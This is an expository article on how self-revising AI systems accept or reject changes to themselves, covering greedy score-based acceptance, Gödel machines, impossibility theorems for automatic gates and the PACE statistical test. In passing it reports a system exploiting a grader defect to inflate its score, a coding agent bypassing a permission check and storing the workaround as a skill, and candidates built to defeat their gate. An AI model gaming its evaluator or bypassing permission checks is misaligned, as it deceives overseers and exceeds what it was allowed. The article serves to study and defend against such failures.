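# Telling valid revision from drift in AI systems that update themselves

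## Self-revision, drift and the decision to accept a change

Some AI systems revise themselves after deployment. For example, a coding agent may edit its own program, an assistant may write a note into its memory after a failed task, or a robot may correct its model of its own body. Researchers usually call this self-improvement, or recursive self-improvement if the system also changes the procedure that produces its later changes. Both terms imply that the changes make the system better, but that still has to be checked. A system may change in response to evidence without improving, because it reacted to noise, adapted to the test, or learned from bad data.

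The proposer is the part of the system, or the people, that suggests a change to the current version, called the incumbent. The changed version is the candidate, and the gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects it as a replacement. A valid revision improves the system on its stated objective, as shown by evidence that was not used to produce the change. Drift is accumulated change that no such evidence supports.

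A false acceptance occurs when a gate accepts a change that brings no real improvement, though papers define this slightly differently. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) counts an acceptance as false if the true gain does not exceed a chosen threshold. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tolerate a small loss and count an acceptance as false only if the loss exceeds that tolerance.

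### The revision loop

A round of revision has four steps. The proposer turns evidence from use, often a handful of failed tasks, into a candidate change. An evaluation runs the candidate on a set of tasks and scores it. The gate accepts or rejects the candidate. Then the system records the outcome, and a careful system records rejected candidates too. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give a reason for keeping the rejected candidates. Suppose two proposals have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, and the gate always picks the second. The gate then adds ten percentage points to the 20% average expected from choosing at random, and nobody can see this from the accepted change alone.

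*Infinity Machine* (2026) documents one such decision for an agent that does research tasks. The candidate was a set of written lessons from earlier sessions, including a warning not to rerun experiments similar to those already in the notes. It scored 0.944 on the tasks open to the loop, against 0.927 for the incumbent, but this gain came from a single run and was within noise. Both versions scored 1.000, the maximum, on held-out tasks, which developers keep away from the proposer, so those tasks could have revealed only a loss. The lessons made the agent run more experiments, at about twice the cost, and the gate rejected them.

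Almost any part of a system can be the thing that changes:

- Weights, the numerical parameters of a model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, describe CodeIt, a language model that writes programs and then trains further on its own search attempts.
- Prompts. In the experiments of Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a model reads its current instruction and four of its failures and writes four new versions of the instruction.
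- Skill documents, which are written procedures that an agent consults during a task. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) has one agent write them for another that solves the tasks.
- Memories. The agent in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) writes scripts for chip-design software and distils its failed tasks into entries in a knowledge store.
- Code. Gong and colleagues cite a coding agent that revised its own orchestration code, the program that coordinates its steps and tools.
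- Models of the environment. One robot in Chu and colleagues' survey detects damage to its body when its camera view stops matching its predictions, and retrains its model of itself until it can move properly again.

### Why checking a fix is harder than finding one

Chu and colleagues offer the broadest account of the loop. Their survey, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covers more than 400 works on world models, which predict what an environment will do after a given action. They reserve their highest level, the "Evolver", for systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail.

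The survey describes four stages in such a system: design, execute, observe and reflect. For example, a robot's grip might slip on an unfamiliar surface. The robot designs a small test push whose result would differ depending on why the grip slipped, executes the push, observes the forces, and reflects on the result by revising its model of contact. The depth of the revision depends on the failure. A small mismatch calls for an adjustment within the task, and a persistent one calls for new parameters. If no hypothesis within the model can explain the mismatch, the model's structure needs to change. The survey counts only lasting, reusable updates, which excludes corrections that disappear when a conversation ends. The updates must also have passed regression checks, which test whether the system has lost any ability it had before the update.

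In the reflect stage, the proposer generates candidate fixes and the gate validates them. Chu and colleagues write that the usual bottleneck is "validating them safely" rather than generating them, though they offer this as a judgement and do not measure it. Hu and Tang's data mostly support the claim. Their models produced rewrites easily, but after the first rewrite of a crude starting instruction, only 4 to 39% of later ones improved on the current version. Telling apart versions that differ by a few points would have taken a few hundred test questions. The claim has a limit, because a gate can only keep improvements that the proposer finds. On a set of school arithmetic problems in the same study, no acceptance rule gained more than 3.1 points.

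The survey names three risks of persistent, automated revision. The first is benchmark overfitting, where the gate's tests are too similar to the training material and the system learns to pass them without getting better at anything else. *EvoSkill v2* reports a crude case. An earlier version of the system, set to maximise its score on a spreadsheet benchmark, found a defect in the grader and wrote a skill to exploit it by repairing the text of the formula and never recalculating. A gate can catch milder cases. In the chip-scripting work, the gate rejected one round of new knowledge based on validation tasks, and separate test tasks confirmed that the round had overfitted.

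Knowledge contamination means that the loop takes in biased or deliberately planted evidence, and the model then degrades, without any visible failure, on inputs unlike those it has seen. No attacker need be involved. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that gets past a permission check to finish a repair, earns a high task score, and stores the workaround as a general repair skill. Later tasks call up the skill without the circumstances in which it arose. (Test answers that leak into training material are contamination as well, and they trouble public benchmarks in particular.)

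The third risk is the misattribution cascade, in which a fix for one fault damages another component. When a robot drops a cup, the cause may lie in its vision, its model of contact, its motors or the cup. If an engineer retrains the grip to make up for a badly calibrated camera, the robot may drop fewer cups but grip everything else worse. Unless the tests cover other objects, the update looks like a success even when its net effect is negative.

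Chu and colleagues propose three safeguards against these risks. The first is to test the system on probe sets, which are held-out questions that developers refresh independently of the training data. The second is "canary deployment", which means releasing an update to a few users first so that regressions show before everyone has it. The third is to run ablations, experiments that remove one update at a time to isolate what it contributes.

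*Phantom Guardrails* (2026) shows why the ablations matter. It studies guards that an agent adds against failures that never happened. A rule that accepts only strict improvements rejects such a guard when it is proposed alone. But when the same guard is batched with a fix for a real failure, the batch improves the score, so the rule accepts both and the useless guard stays. If this happens with probability q in each round, the chance that the guard is in place after k rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is about 65% after ten rounds at 10% a round.

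These proposals handle contamination least well. Fresh probes reveal it only if they happen to include the inputs on which the bad evidence does harm, and none of the remedies involves checking where the evidence came from. Gong and colleagues do call for checking the provenance of experience before it can influence lasting changes.

### Drift in the system, change in the world

A system can also get worse without being modified, because the world changes and leaves the model out of date. Engineers call this concept drift. Chu and colleagues list changing website layouts, shifting social norms and recalibrated scientific instruments as examples. An agent that has learned where the buttons are on a booking site will start to fail when the site moves them, even though the agent's weights and prompt are the same.

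Concept drift is a reason to revise, while drift in the system is a reason to stop revising or to go back to an earlier version. Both can lower success rates in the same way, but saved versions help to tell them apart. If an old version does as badly on today's tasks as the current one, the world has probably changed. If the old version still does well on them, a revision is the more likely cause. Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, with the evaluator and environment held fixed across versions, because a stricter evaluator can also make an unchanged system look worse. An old test set can mislead too, because it describes the world as it was and may give a lower score to a revision that the changed world requires.

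A system can change without drifting. Gong and colleagues note that persistent change "is not necessarily unsafe", and the size of a change is weak evidence of whether it is drift. A complete rewrite is a valid revision if good held-out evidence supports it, whereas thirty one-word edits amount to drift if each was accepted because of a lucky score.

A rising score does not show that an update is an improvement either, even when the rise is not due to luck. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this with a small construction. A benchmark scores a program on a fixed number of tasks, each with a time limit. The first program can solve every task but always finishes just after the limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program finish one more task in time but leaves it unable to solve another at all. A gate that measures the benchmark score without error accepts every update.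 By the end, the score has risen from zero to half the tasks, while the number of tasks the program can solve with unlimited time has halved.

### "Keep it if the score went up"

Most self-revising systems decide whether to accept a change by comparing two scores. They test the current version and the proposed one on a small development set, a collection of examples reused to choose among changes, and adopt the proposed version if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) summarizes this rule as "keep it if the score went up" and proposes a statistical test to replace it. Others call the rule greedy acceptance.

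A rule that accepts any edit that scores strictly higher on a development set can often accept edits that do nothing. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 70% and the development set has 40 questions. The standard error of the system's score, the typical size of the chance variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.072, or about 7 points, which is three questions. If the unedited and edited versions each answer 40 questions independently, they tie about 10% of the time. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be ahead, so the rule accepts a useless edit about 45% of the time. After five useless edits, with fresh scores for both versions each time, the chance that the rule has accepted at least one is about 95%.

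A longer test does not help against useless edits. With 400 questions, ties are rarer, so the chance that such an edit passes rises from 45% to 48%. A longer test does help against harmful edits. An edit that lowers true accuracy from 70% to 65% passes about 27% of the time on 40 questions and about 6% on 400. Giving both versions the same questions also helps, because most answers then agree and cancel out. If the versions disagree on eight of the 40 questions and chance alone decides which is right, the useless edit passes about 36% of the time.

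The accepted edits also look better than they are. Hu and Tang call this the winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins because he has overestimated the prize. They consider a candidate edit whose true effect is a loss equal to the noise in the comparison, about 10 points for the independent 40-question tests. It passes roughly one time in six. When it passes, its measured effect exceeds its true effect by an average of 1.53 times the noise, so the log records an average gain of about 5 points for an edit that loses about 10.

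Their experiments, in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions and 600 held-out questions served as the check, show how large the distortion becomes over a whole run. With 16 questions in the development set, the final score there exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points; with 256 questions the excess was 1 to 5. The starkest results come from four runs each on two text-classification tasks that began with an already competent instruction. On 16 questions the loops showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points. Held-out accuracy had moved by −2.2 points and by nothing. Gao and colleagues, with other models and tasks, put the average share of inferior updates among those that greedy acceptance let through at 45.59%. (The likeness to the 45% above is an accident, since that figure is the chance that a useless edit passes.)

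The evidence does not show that greedy acceptance ruins systems. Starting from a crude one-sentence instruction, Hu and Tang's greedy loops gained about 14 held-out points on one classification task, even with 16 questions. Two of the stricter rules they tried ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, differences that chance could explain. A conventional significance test did worse, ending 7.4 points below greedy acceptance on the same classification task with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger. Hu and Tang suggest that an incumbent with a lucky score may itself be a safeguard, because later candidates, including real improvements, struggle to beat its inflated score. Gao and colleagues found the reverse, with a statistical gate achieving the highest average final gain of those they compared. The inflation of a loop's own score therefore looks well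 established, but whether a stricter gate produces a better final system seems to depend on the set-up.

### What any gate has to settle

*EvoSkill v2* sends the proposer's machine only training material and the scores on it, not validation or test attempts. This stops the proposer from reading the answers, but a faulty grader would still cause the gate to accept or reject changes wrongly.

Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions they had not used for selection. This removed the average bias from the measured gain but left a typical error of about 6 points, as large as many of the gains in question.

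Gong and colleagues want the authority to approve lasting changes kept separate from the ability to propose them. They add that a second evaluator is not independent if it shares the first one's blind spots. They also say that when a candidate would alter the approval gate itself, approval has to stay with an authority that the candidate cannot modify or replace.

Rollback, the return to an earlier version, fully undoes a bad change only if nothing else has been built on it. The system may already have turned a faulty memory into a skill and used that skill to produce training data for a successor, in which case deleting the memory repairs neither the skill nor the successor. If the system controls physical equipment, restoring the old software does not reverse what the equipment has already done.

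## Requiring a proof of improvement (the Gödel machine)

The gates described so far accept or reject changes based on test scores, which can rise by luck. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes requiring a formal proof instead. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility here usually means the total reward the machine will collect over the rest of its life. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

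### How the machine decides

The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that each is worth making. Each line of a proof must be an axiom (a starting assumption), an observed fact about the machine's own memory, or a consequence of earlier lines, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step. Once the proof searcher proves that a rewrite is worth making, the machine switches to the new code.

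That theorem compares two futures from a given moment t:

utility if the machine switches at t > utility if it does not switch at t

If the machine does not switch, the old program keeps running and searching for other rewrites. A proposed rewrite therefore has to be better than keeping the old program, including any later rewrites that program might find. Suppose a rewrite would double the reward from today's tasks but delete the proof searcher. Greedy acceptance would adopt it, but a Gödel machine would do so only if it could prove that the gain outweighs the value of all the later rewrites it gives up. For this reason Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal", although it is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, its utility function and its initial proof searcher.

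The proof also has to cover what happens after the switch, because the new code may rewrite itself again. Schmidhuber uses this requirement to answer the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive. The machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking into account all its consequences for later changes.

A candidate revision may replace the gate that approves revisions. Gong and colleagues would leave approval of such a change to an authority the candidate cannot modify. Schmidhuber lets the machine replace its own proof searcher or utility function if it first proves that the replacement is better by the current utility function.

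### What the proof rests on

The proof searcher can reason only about what its axioms describe. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

- Hardware: how the machine's memory changes from one step to the next.
- Rewards and costs: for instance, that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11".
- Environment: how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. The axioms can leave this uncertain by naming a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
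- Uncertainty: the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, which the machine needs to derive expected values.
- Initial state: the contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own program.
- Utility: the goal to maximise.

Some useful proofs may be short. If a rewrite makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes negligible time to install, the machine may be able to prove that switching has higher utility than not switching, without calculating either utility.

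A proof avoids the winner's curse because it uses no noisy scores, but it still depends on evidence about the world through its axioms. If the environment axioms state that a booking site never moves its buttons, and the site then moves them, the machine could produce a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Why such proofs are hard to obtain

Uncertainty alone does not rule out a proof, because the axioms can include probability theory. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the proof with a statistical test, agrees on this point. It attributes the difficulty to obtaining a model of a complex learning system and then a proof about it.

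*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a coding agent of the same name, calls proofs of improvement impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. Even a seemingly useful addition, such as a testing tool, may confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up, and its effect depends on the language model's training and on the task. Proving a gain would require axioms that predict how the model's trained weights respond to the new tool, and nobody has such axioms. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aligns a newer self-improvement scheme with the Gödel machine, but that scheme's axioms and utility function also have to come from outside.

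Even with good axioms, the search may take too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and it divides its time among them according to probabilities fixed in advance. If the right program has probability P and needs f steps, the search takes on the order of f / P steps. In the simplest version all instructions are equally likely, so a program of 20 instructions drawn from a set of 10 has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The search then takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running the right program once. This factor stays the same as problems get harder, which makes the search optimal in one common computer science sense. It still slows the machine down, at least until the machine finds a provable way to speed up its searcher.

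The machine faces a logical problem when it tries to replace the proof searcher itself. To justify the replacement, it must prove that the new searcher's theorems will be true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this result to a machine that considers modifying its own source code. Such a machine cannot even prove that the reasoning it used before the change was sound.

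Relaxing the demand for trust creates another risk. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study an agent that treats its future versions as part of its environment. One naive approach in their model leads to the "procrastination paradox", in which the agent puts off an important task forever because it always reasons that a later version will do it.

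These points cast doubt on how often the machine could find proofs for the rewrites that matter most. They do not refute Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof and assumes that the axioms are consistent. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Steunebrink said that work on an implementation was ongoing. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reports that none existed at the time, and nobody seems to have completed one since.

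### Proofs of narrower claims

It is easier to prove that a change is safe than that it is an improvement, at least if "safe" has a simple definition. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a gate that uses such a safety proof. Suppose a system's behaviour has a margin m before it becomes unsafe, and a change of size d in the weights can shift the behaviour by at most L × d. Then every change smaller than m / L is safe, and the gate can accept it without testing it.

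Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and restricted the changes to 147,456 adjustable parameters. The gate accepted no unsafe changes and 35.2% of the safe ones. The safety guarantee holds only if the estimate of L is right. When Scrivens derived L mathematically instead of estimating it, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 parameters. The gate does not establish whether the changes it accepts improve the model.

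Scrivens calculates how many safe changes a gate can accept if it classifies changes by their features instead of proving them safe. If the gate may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, and safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the feature it uses, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 in a million for a gate based on proofs, assuming it can prove half of the safe changes safe. At the rate measured on GPT-2, the figure would be 352,000.

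In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in program verification and language models is a reason to revisit self-modifying systems, and to require each modification to come with a proof. The aim would be to prove properties of the whole system that hold even as it changes.

### No automatic gate is both sound and complete

Better theorem provers would ease some of these practical problems, but there is also a limit that no automatic gate can overcome. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues treat an agent as a program and give each program a true score, which a computer may not be able to calculate. A gate is a procedure that takes the incumbent and the candidate and always stops with a yes or a no. It is sound if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than the incumbent, and complete if it accepts all such candidates.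 Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

By Theorem 1, no gate is both sound and complete for all programs. In the proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so it is no improvement and the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so it is an improvement and the gate is not complete.

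Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can run the gate on its own code without circularity. The argument also works for any other score that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues concede that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem. Rice showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed incumbent, "scores higher than the incumbent" is one such undecidable property. Moser and colleagues' proof adds a concrete candidate that defeats the gate by consulting it, which they present as the formal counterpart of an agent that learns to exploit its evaluator. Schmidhuber had already replied to the objection from Rice's theorem by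 arguing that a Gödel machine ignores improvements it cannot prove and deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime, whereas the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs.

Theorem 2 goes further beyond Rice's theorem because the gate's task is easier. The gate receives the proposer's full code and only has to return one improvement, if the proposer offers any, rather than judge every candidate. The proposer in the proof offers one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the gate's search and checks which proposal it returns. If the search returns the special candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search returns a copy of the incumbent or finishes without returning a proposal, the special candidate outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement on offer.

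Adding randomness does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the right verdict on every pair with probability at least two-thirds. Because it always stops, there are only finitely many possible sequences of flips for a given pair. An ordinary program could try them all, add up the probabilities of those that lead to acceptance, and accept if the total is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

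Letting the gate remember earlier decisions doesn't help either, because in any given state it acts like a gate without memory, and some candidate defeats that gate.

Keeping the gate's code secret gives some protection, because a proposer without access to the code cannot construct the candidate that defeats the gate. That candidate still exists, so the gate still lacks the guarantee for all programs, but the system may never come across it. Moser and colleagues expect this protection to weaken with use, since every verdict and every leaked reviewer comment helps the proposer predict the gate's decisions.

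### Limits restore the guarantee for the bounded score

Theorems 1 and 2 need candidates that can run without a time limit. In Theorem 3, the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps, looks at no more than B proposals, and gives the proposer a limited time to produce each one. A program's bounded score counts only what it achieves within T steps, and the gate returns the first candidate with a higher bounded score than the incumbent. This search always stops. It never returns a candidate without a higher bounded score, and it always finds one if there is one among the B proposals and the proposer delivers them all in time.

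The candidate that contradicts the gate is now harmless. It would have to run the whole search itself, which takes longer than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

The theorem covers only the bounded score, and it requires the gate to calculate that score exactly. For an agent in an uncertain environment, this calculation requires the probability of every observation and a sum over every possible sequence of events. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ sequences. Real gates instead estimate the score from a small sample of runs, which brings back the noise that makes greedy acceptance unreliable.

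### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

Proposition 2 describes the chain of updates from the previous section, in which a gate that measures the bounded score without error still lets the system get worse. With six tasks, the chain has three updates. In the table, the bounded score counts tasks solved in time, and the true score also counts tasks solved late.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
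|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |

The gate cannot evaluate late answers, so it counts each gain but not the loss that comes with it. The chain involves no adversary, and none of its candidates consults the gate.

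A later test with a larger time limit exposes the loss, because late answers then count. The original version scores 6 and the final version scores 3. The comparison has to include an earlier version, because the final version has no late answers left and scores 3 under either limit. Retesting only the final version would make the benchmark look accurate.

Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed limit in each round, to keep the loop fast, and an occasional test with a larger limit. Even the larger limit misses any answer that takes longer still. They leave open how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these tests.

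Whether the chain counts as drift depends on the stated objective. If answers after the time limit are worthless to users, the three updates are valid revisions that take the system from no useful answers to three. The updates are drift if the objective is to solve as many tasks as possible, however long that takes.

### What worst-case results mean in practice

The impossibility theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible program and proposer. A gate without such a guarantee can still be right about nearly all the changes that a particular proposer makes. Similarly, no tool can decide for every program whether it will stop, but ordinary testing finds many infinite loops.

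A gate that requires proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, is sound but incomplete. Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list every pair of programs for which a proof of improvement exists by going through all possible proofs one at a time. It cannot list every pair for which the improvement is real, because it would have to confirm that certain incumbents run forever without giving an answer, and no amount of waiting can confirm this. The list of provable improvements must therefore omit some real ones. It must omit infinitely many, because a programmer could complete the list by hand if only finitely many were missing.

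This result does not show how often a proof-based gate would miss an improvement in practice. The gate might miss only odd changes that no proposer would suggest, or it might miss most of the changes worth making. The second seems more likely for agents built on language models, because Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove much about even something as simple as an added tool.

Moser and colleagues recommend combining partial safeguards, including tests with explicit limits, restrictions on the kinds of change a proposer may make, staged deployment, and strict checks that risk missing an improvement to avoid accepting a bad change. One such check accepts a candidate only if its estimated score beats the incumbent's by more than the estimate's possible error.

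The theorems apply only to fully automated gates, so they do not cover human judgement. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop. But the theorems provide no evidence that people judge changes well, and a reviewer who looked only at the bounded score would approve all three updates in the table.

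## Testing prompt edits on a small, reused question set (PACE)

Without a proof about a candidate, a gate has to judge it by a sample of its answers. Statistical methods can account for the noise in one such sample. But a self-revising system may try dozens of candidates on the same few questions, and a margin for noise that is large enough for one comparison is too small for the whole series.

### Why a test set wears out

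Greedy acceptance amounts to a long series of uncorrected significance tests. ZayxShawn compares it to p-hacking, the practice of running many analyses on one dataset and reporting whichever reaches significance. A stricter threshold slows the problem but doesn't end it. If a gate has a 5% chance of accepting any one useless edit, it has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one out of 20.

That calculation treats the edits as independent. In practice, each result influences what the system tries next, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a set contains 40 yes/no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 sheets of random guesses. He keeps the sheets that score above half, about 44 of them, and makes a final sheet from their majority answer to each question. The final sheet should score about 80% because each score gave him a little information about the answers,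 but he would still score 50% on new questions.

Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis, and two papers from 2015 proposed ways to reuse a test set more times before analysts overfit to it. *The Reusable Holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, places a filter between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst works freely on a training set and queries the filter for a figure such as the accuracy of a new version. The filter computes that figure on both sets. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more, the analyst has probably overfitted, and the filter returns the held-out result with random noise added. The filter can answer a great many queries this way, as long as the two sets disagree on only a limited number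 of them.

Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard changes only if a submission beats the best score so far by a set step, and it then shows the new score rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. If the best score is 70% and the step is 5 points, a submission that scores 73% leaves the leaderboard at 70%, and one that scores 77% moves it to 75%. The person with the 100 random sheets would see the leaderboard change a handful of times instead of learning 100 scores.

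ZayxShawn cites both papers for their diagnosis of the problem but wants a remedy that works in an unattended loop. Adding questions only delays the problem, because chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Using new questions every round would solve it, but few agents have a steady supply of labelled ones. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so that number must be known in advance.

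### How PACE decides

PACE, short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, starts from a paired comparison. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions, and the gate ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. Only the disagreements show which version is better. PACE then treats those disagreements as a series of bets on the candidate:

1. The gate starts each candidate with a wealth of E = 1.
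2. At each disagreement, it sets w = 1 if the candidate was right and w = 0 if the incumbent was right.
3. It replaces E with E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)), where λ is the share of its wealth that it stakes.
4. It accepts the candidate as soon as E ≥ 1/α, where α is the tolerated chance of a false acceptance. If the questions run out first, it rejects the candidate.

With the defaults of λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. A candidate with no losses passes the threshold on its eighth win, when its wealth rises from 17.1 to 25.6. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, because nine bring its wealth to only 19.2.

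| Losses | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 |

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long he plays. If the chance were higher, he could profit on average by quitting at 20, which a fair game does not allow. Bets on a useless candidate are fair because it wins half of the disagreements, and bets on a harmful one are worse than fair because it wins fewer. The gate therefore accepts a useless or harmful candidate with a probability of at most 5%.

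An ordinary significance test gives this assurance only if the experimenter fixes the number of questions beforehand. An experimenter who checks after every question and stops at the first significant result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Ville's inequality holds whenever the gambler quits, so PACE can check after each question and stop early. Statisticians call such a test "anytime-valid".

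PACE protects strongly against accepting useless edits. In the earlier 40-question example, where the two versions disagree on eight questions, a useless edit has about a 36% chance of passing greedy acceptance. To pass PACE it must win all eight, which has a 1 in 256 chance.

PACE's drawback is that it misses real improvements. An edit that wins seven disagreements and loses one ends with a wealth of about 8.5, and PACE rejects it even though it gained 15 percentage points on the 40 questions. A fixed-length paired test would accept the same edit, because a useless edit would win at least seven of eight disagreements only 3.5% of the time.

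The result also depends on the stake, λ. At λ = 0.5, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, so PACE would reject an edit that wins 60% of them more often than not, however many questions it used. A stake of 0.2 would suit that edit better, but nobody knows the right stake before the test.

### Results with and without an improvement to find

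ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models solved school arithmetic problems using a prompt that another language model edited once per round. The gate used a development set of 40 questions. ZayxShawn audited each decision on a separate set of 120 questions that the gate did not use. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit questions did not rise.

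One set of runs, with five random seeds, started from a prompt containing a deliberately harmful instruction. Removing it was a large improvement that the gate had to distinguish from the proposer's other edits. These runs excluded the smallest model, which could not do the arithmetic even without the instruction. In the other set, with three seeds, no large improvement was available, and the models sampled their answers at random, as deployed agents often do.

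| Runs | Model size | Rule | Acceptances per run | False | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| Planted fault | 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Planted fault | 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| Planted fault | 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No large gain available | 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| No large gain available | 0.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
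| No large gain available | 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| No large gain available | 1.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| No large gain available | 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| No large gain available | 3B | PACE | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

In tests with a planted fault, PACE accepted the one real improvement in every run and nothing else. It also stopped many comparisons early, and on the 1.5B model it needed 1,712 evaluations, about 18% fewer than the 2,080 for greedy acceptance. On the 3B model, PACE's average accuracy was 20 points higher than greedy acceptance's, but greedy acceptance had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, and ZayxShawn treats the difference as possible noise. A fixed-length paired test matched PACE's accuracy on both models, so for a gain this obvious the betting scheme adds little beyond early stopping.

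PACE missed some improvements on a milder fault, where a full fix would gain about 18 points. It gained 14 points on average and made no false acceptances. Greedy acceptance gained the full 18, although 17% of the edits it accepted made the model worse.

Greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt even where no large gain was available. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, and the 1.5B model lost 3.1, with a standard deviation of 7.0. The 3B model lost nothing, even though the audit labelled every accepted edit false. Greedy acceptance therefore consistently made needless changes, but lower accuracy is a risk mainly for the weakest model.

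PACE also made mistakes in these runs. It averaged 0.3 acceptances per run over three runs on each of the two smaller models, which means it accepted one candidate on each. The 33% appears to be an average over runs, in which case both acceptances were false. That is compatible with a rule that lets through up to one useless candidate in 20.

ZayxShawn also tried a rule that limits the share of false acceptances across the whole run. It accepted no edits when no improvement was available, but it was too cautious when there was one. With α at 0.01 it missed the 57-point improvement, and with 20 development questions it gained only 41 points on average. PACE found the improvement at every setting tried, with α from 0.01 to 0.10 and 20 to 80 questions. However, a 57-point gain is easy to detect, so this is a lenient test of PACE's sensitivity.

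The pattern held on a second arithmetic dataset and on multiple-choice science questions. In runs without a planted fault, PACE made no changes, while greedy acceptance made 12 to 16 per run, 67 to 93% of which were false.

### What the guarantee leaves out

PACE's 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate edit, not to the whole run, so a system that tries 100 useless edits could accept up to five on average. ZayxShawn argues that a per-candidate limit is enough in practice because greedy acceptance has a far higher error rate at every step. The next section describes a gate with a limit for the whole run.

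Reusing the development set is a more serious problem because it can break the guarantee's assumption that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each disagreement. If the proposer could read the 40 questions, it might write their answers into the prompt. The candidate would then win nearly every disagreement without being better on any other question, and no choice of λ or α would help. A proposer that learns from past decisions can cause milder forms of the same effect, though a gate that reports only "accepted" or "rejected" leaks much less information than one that reports scores.

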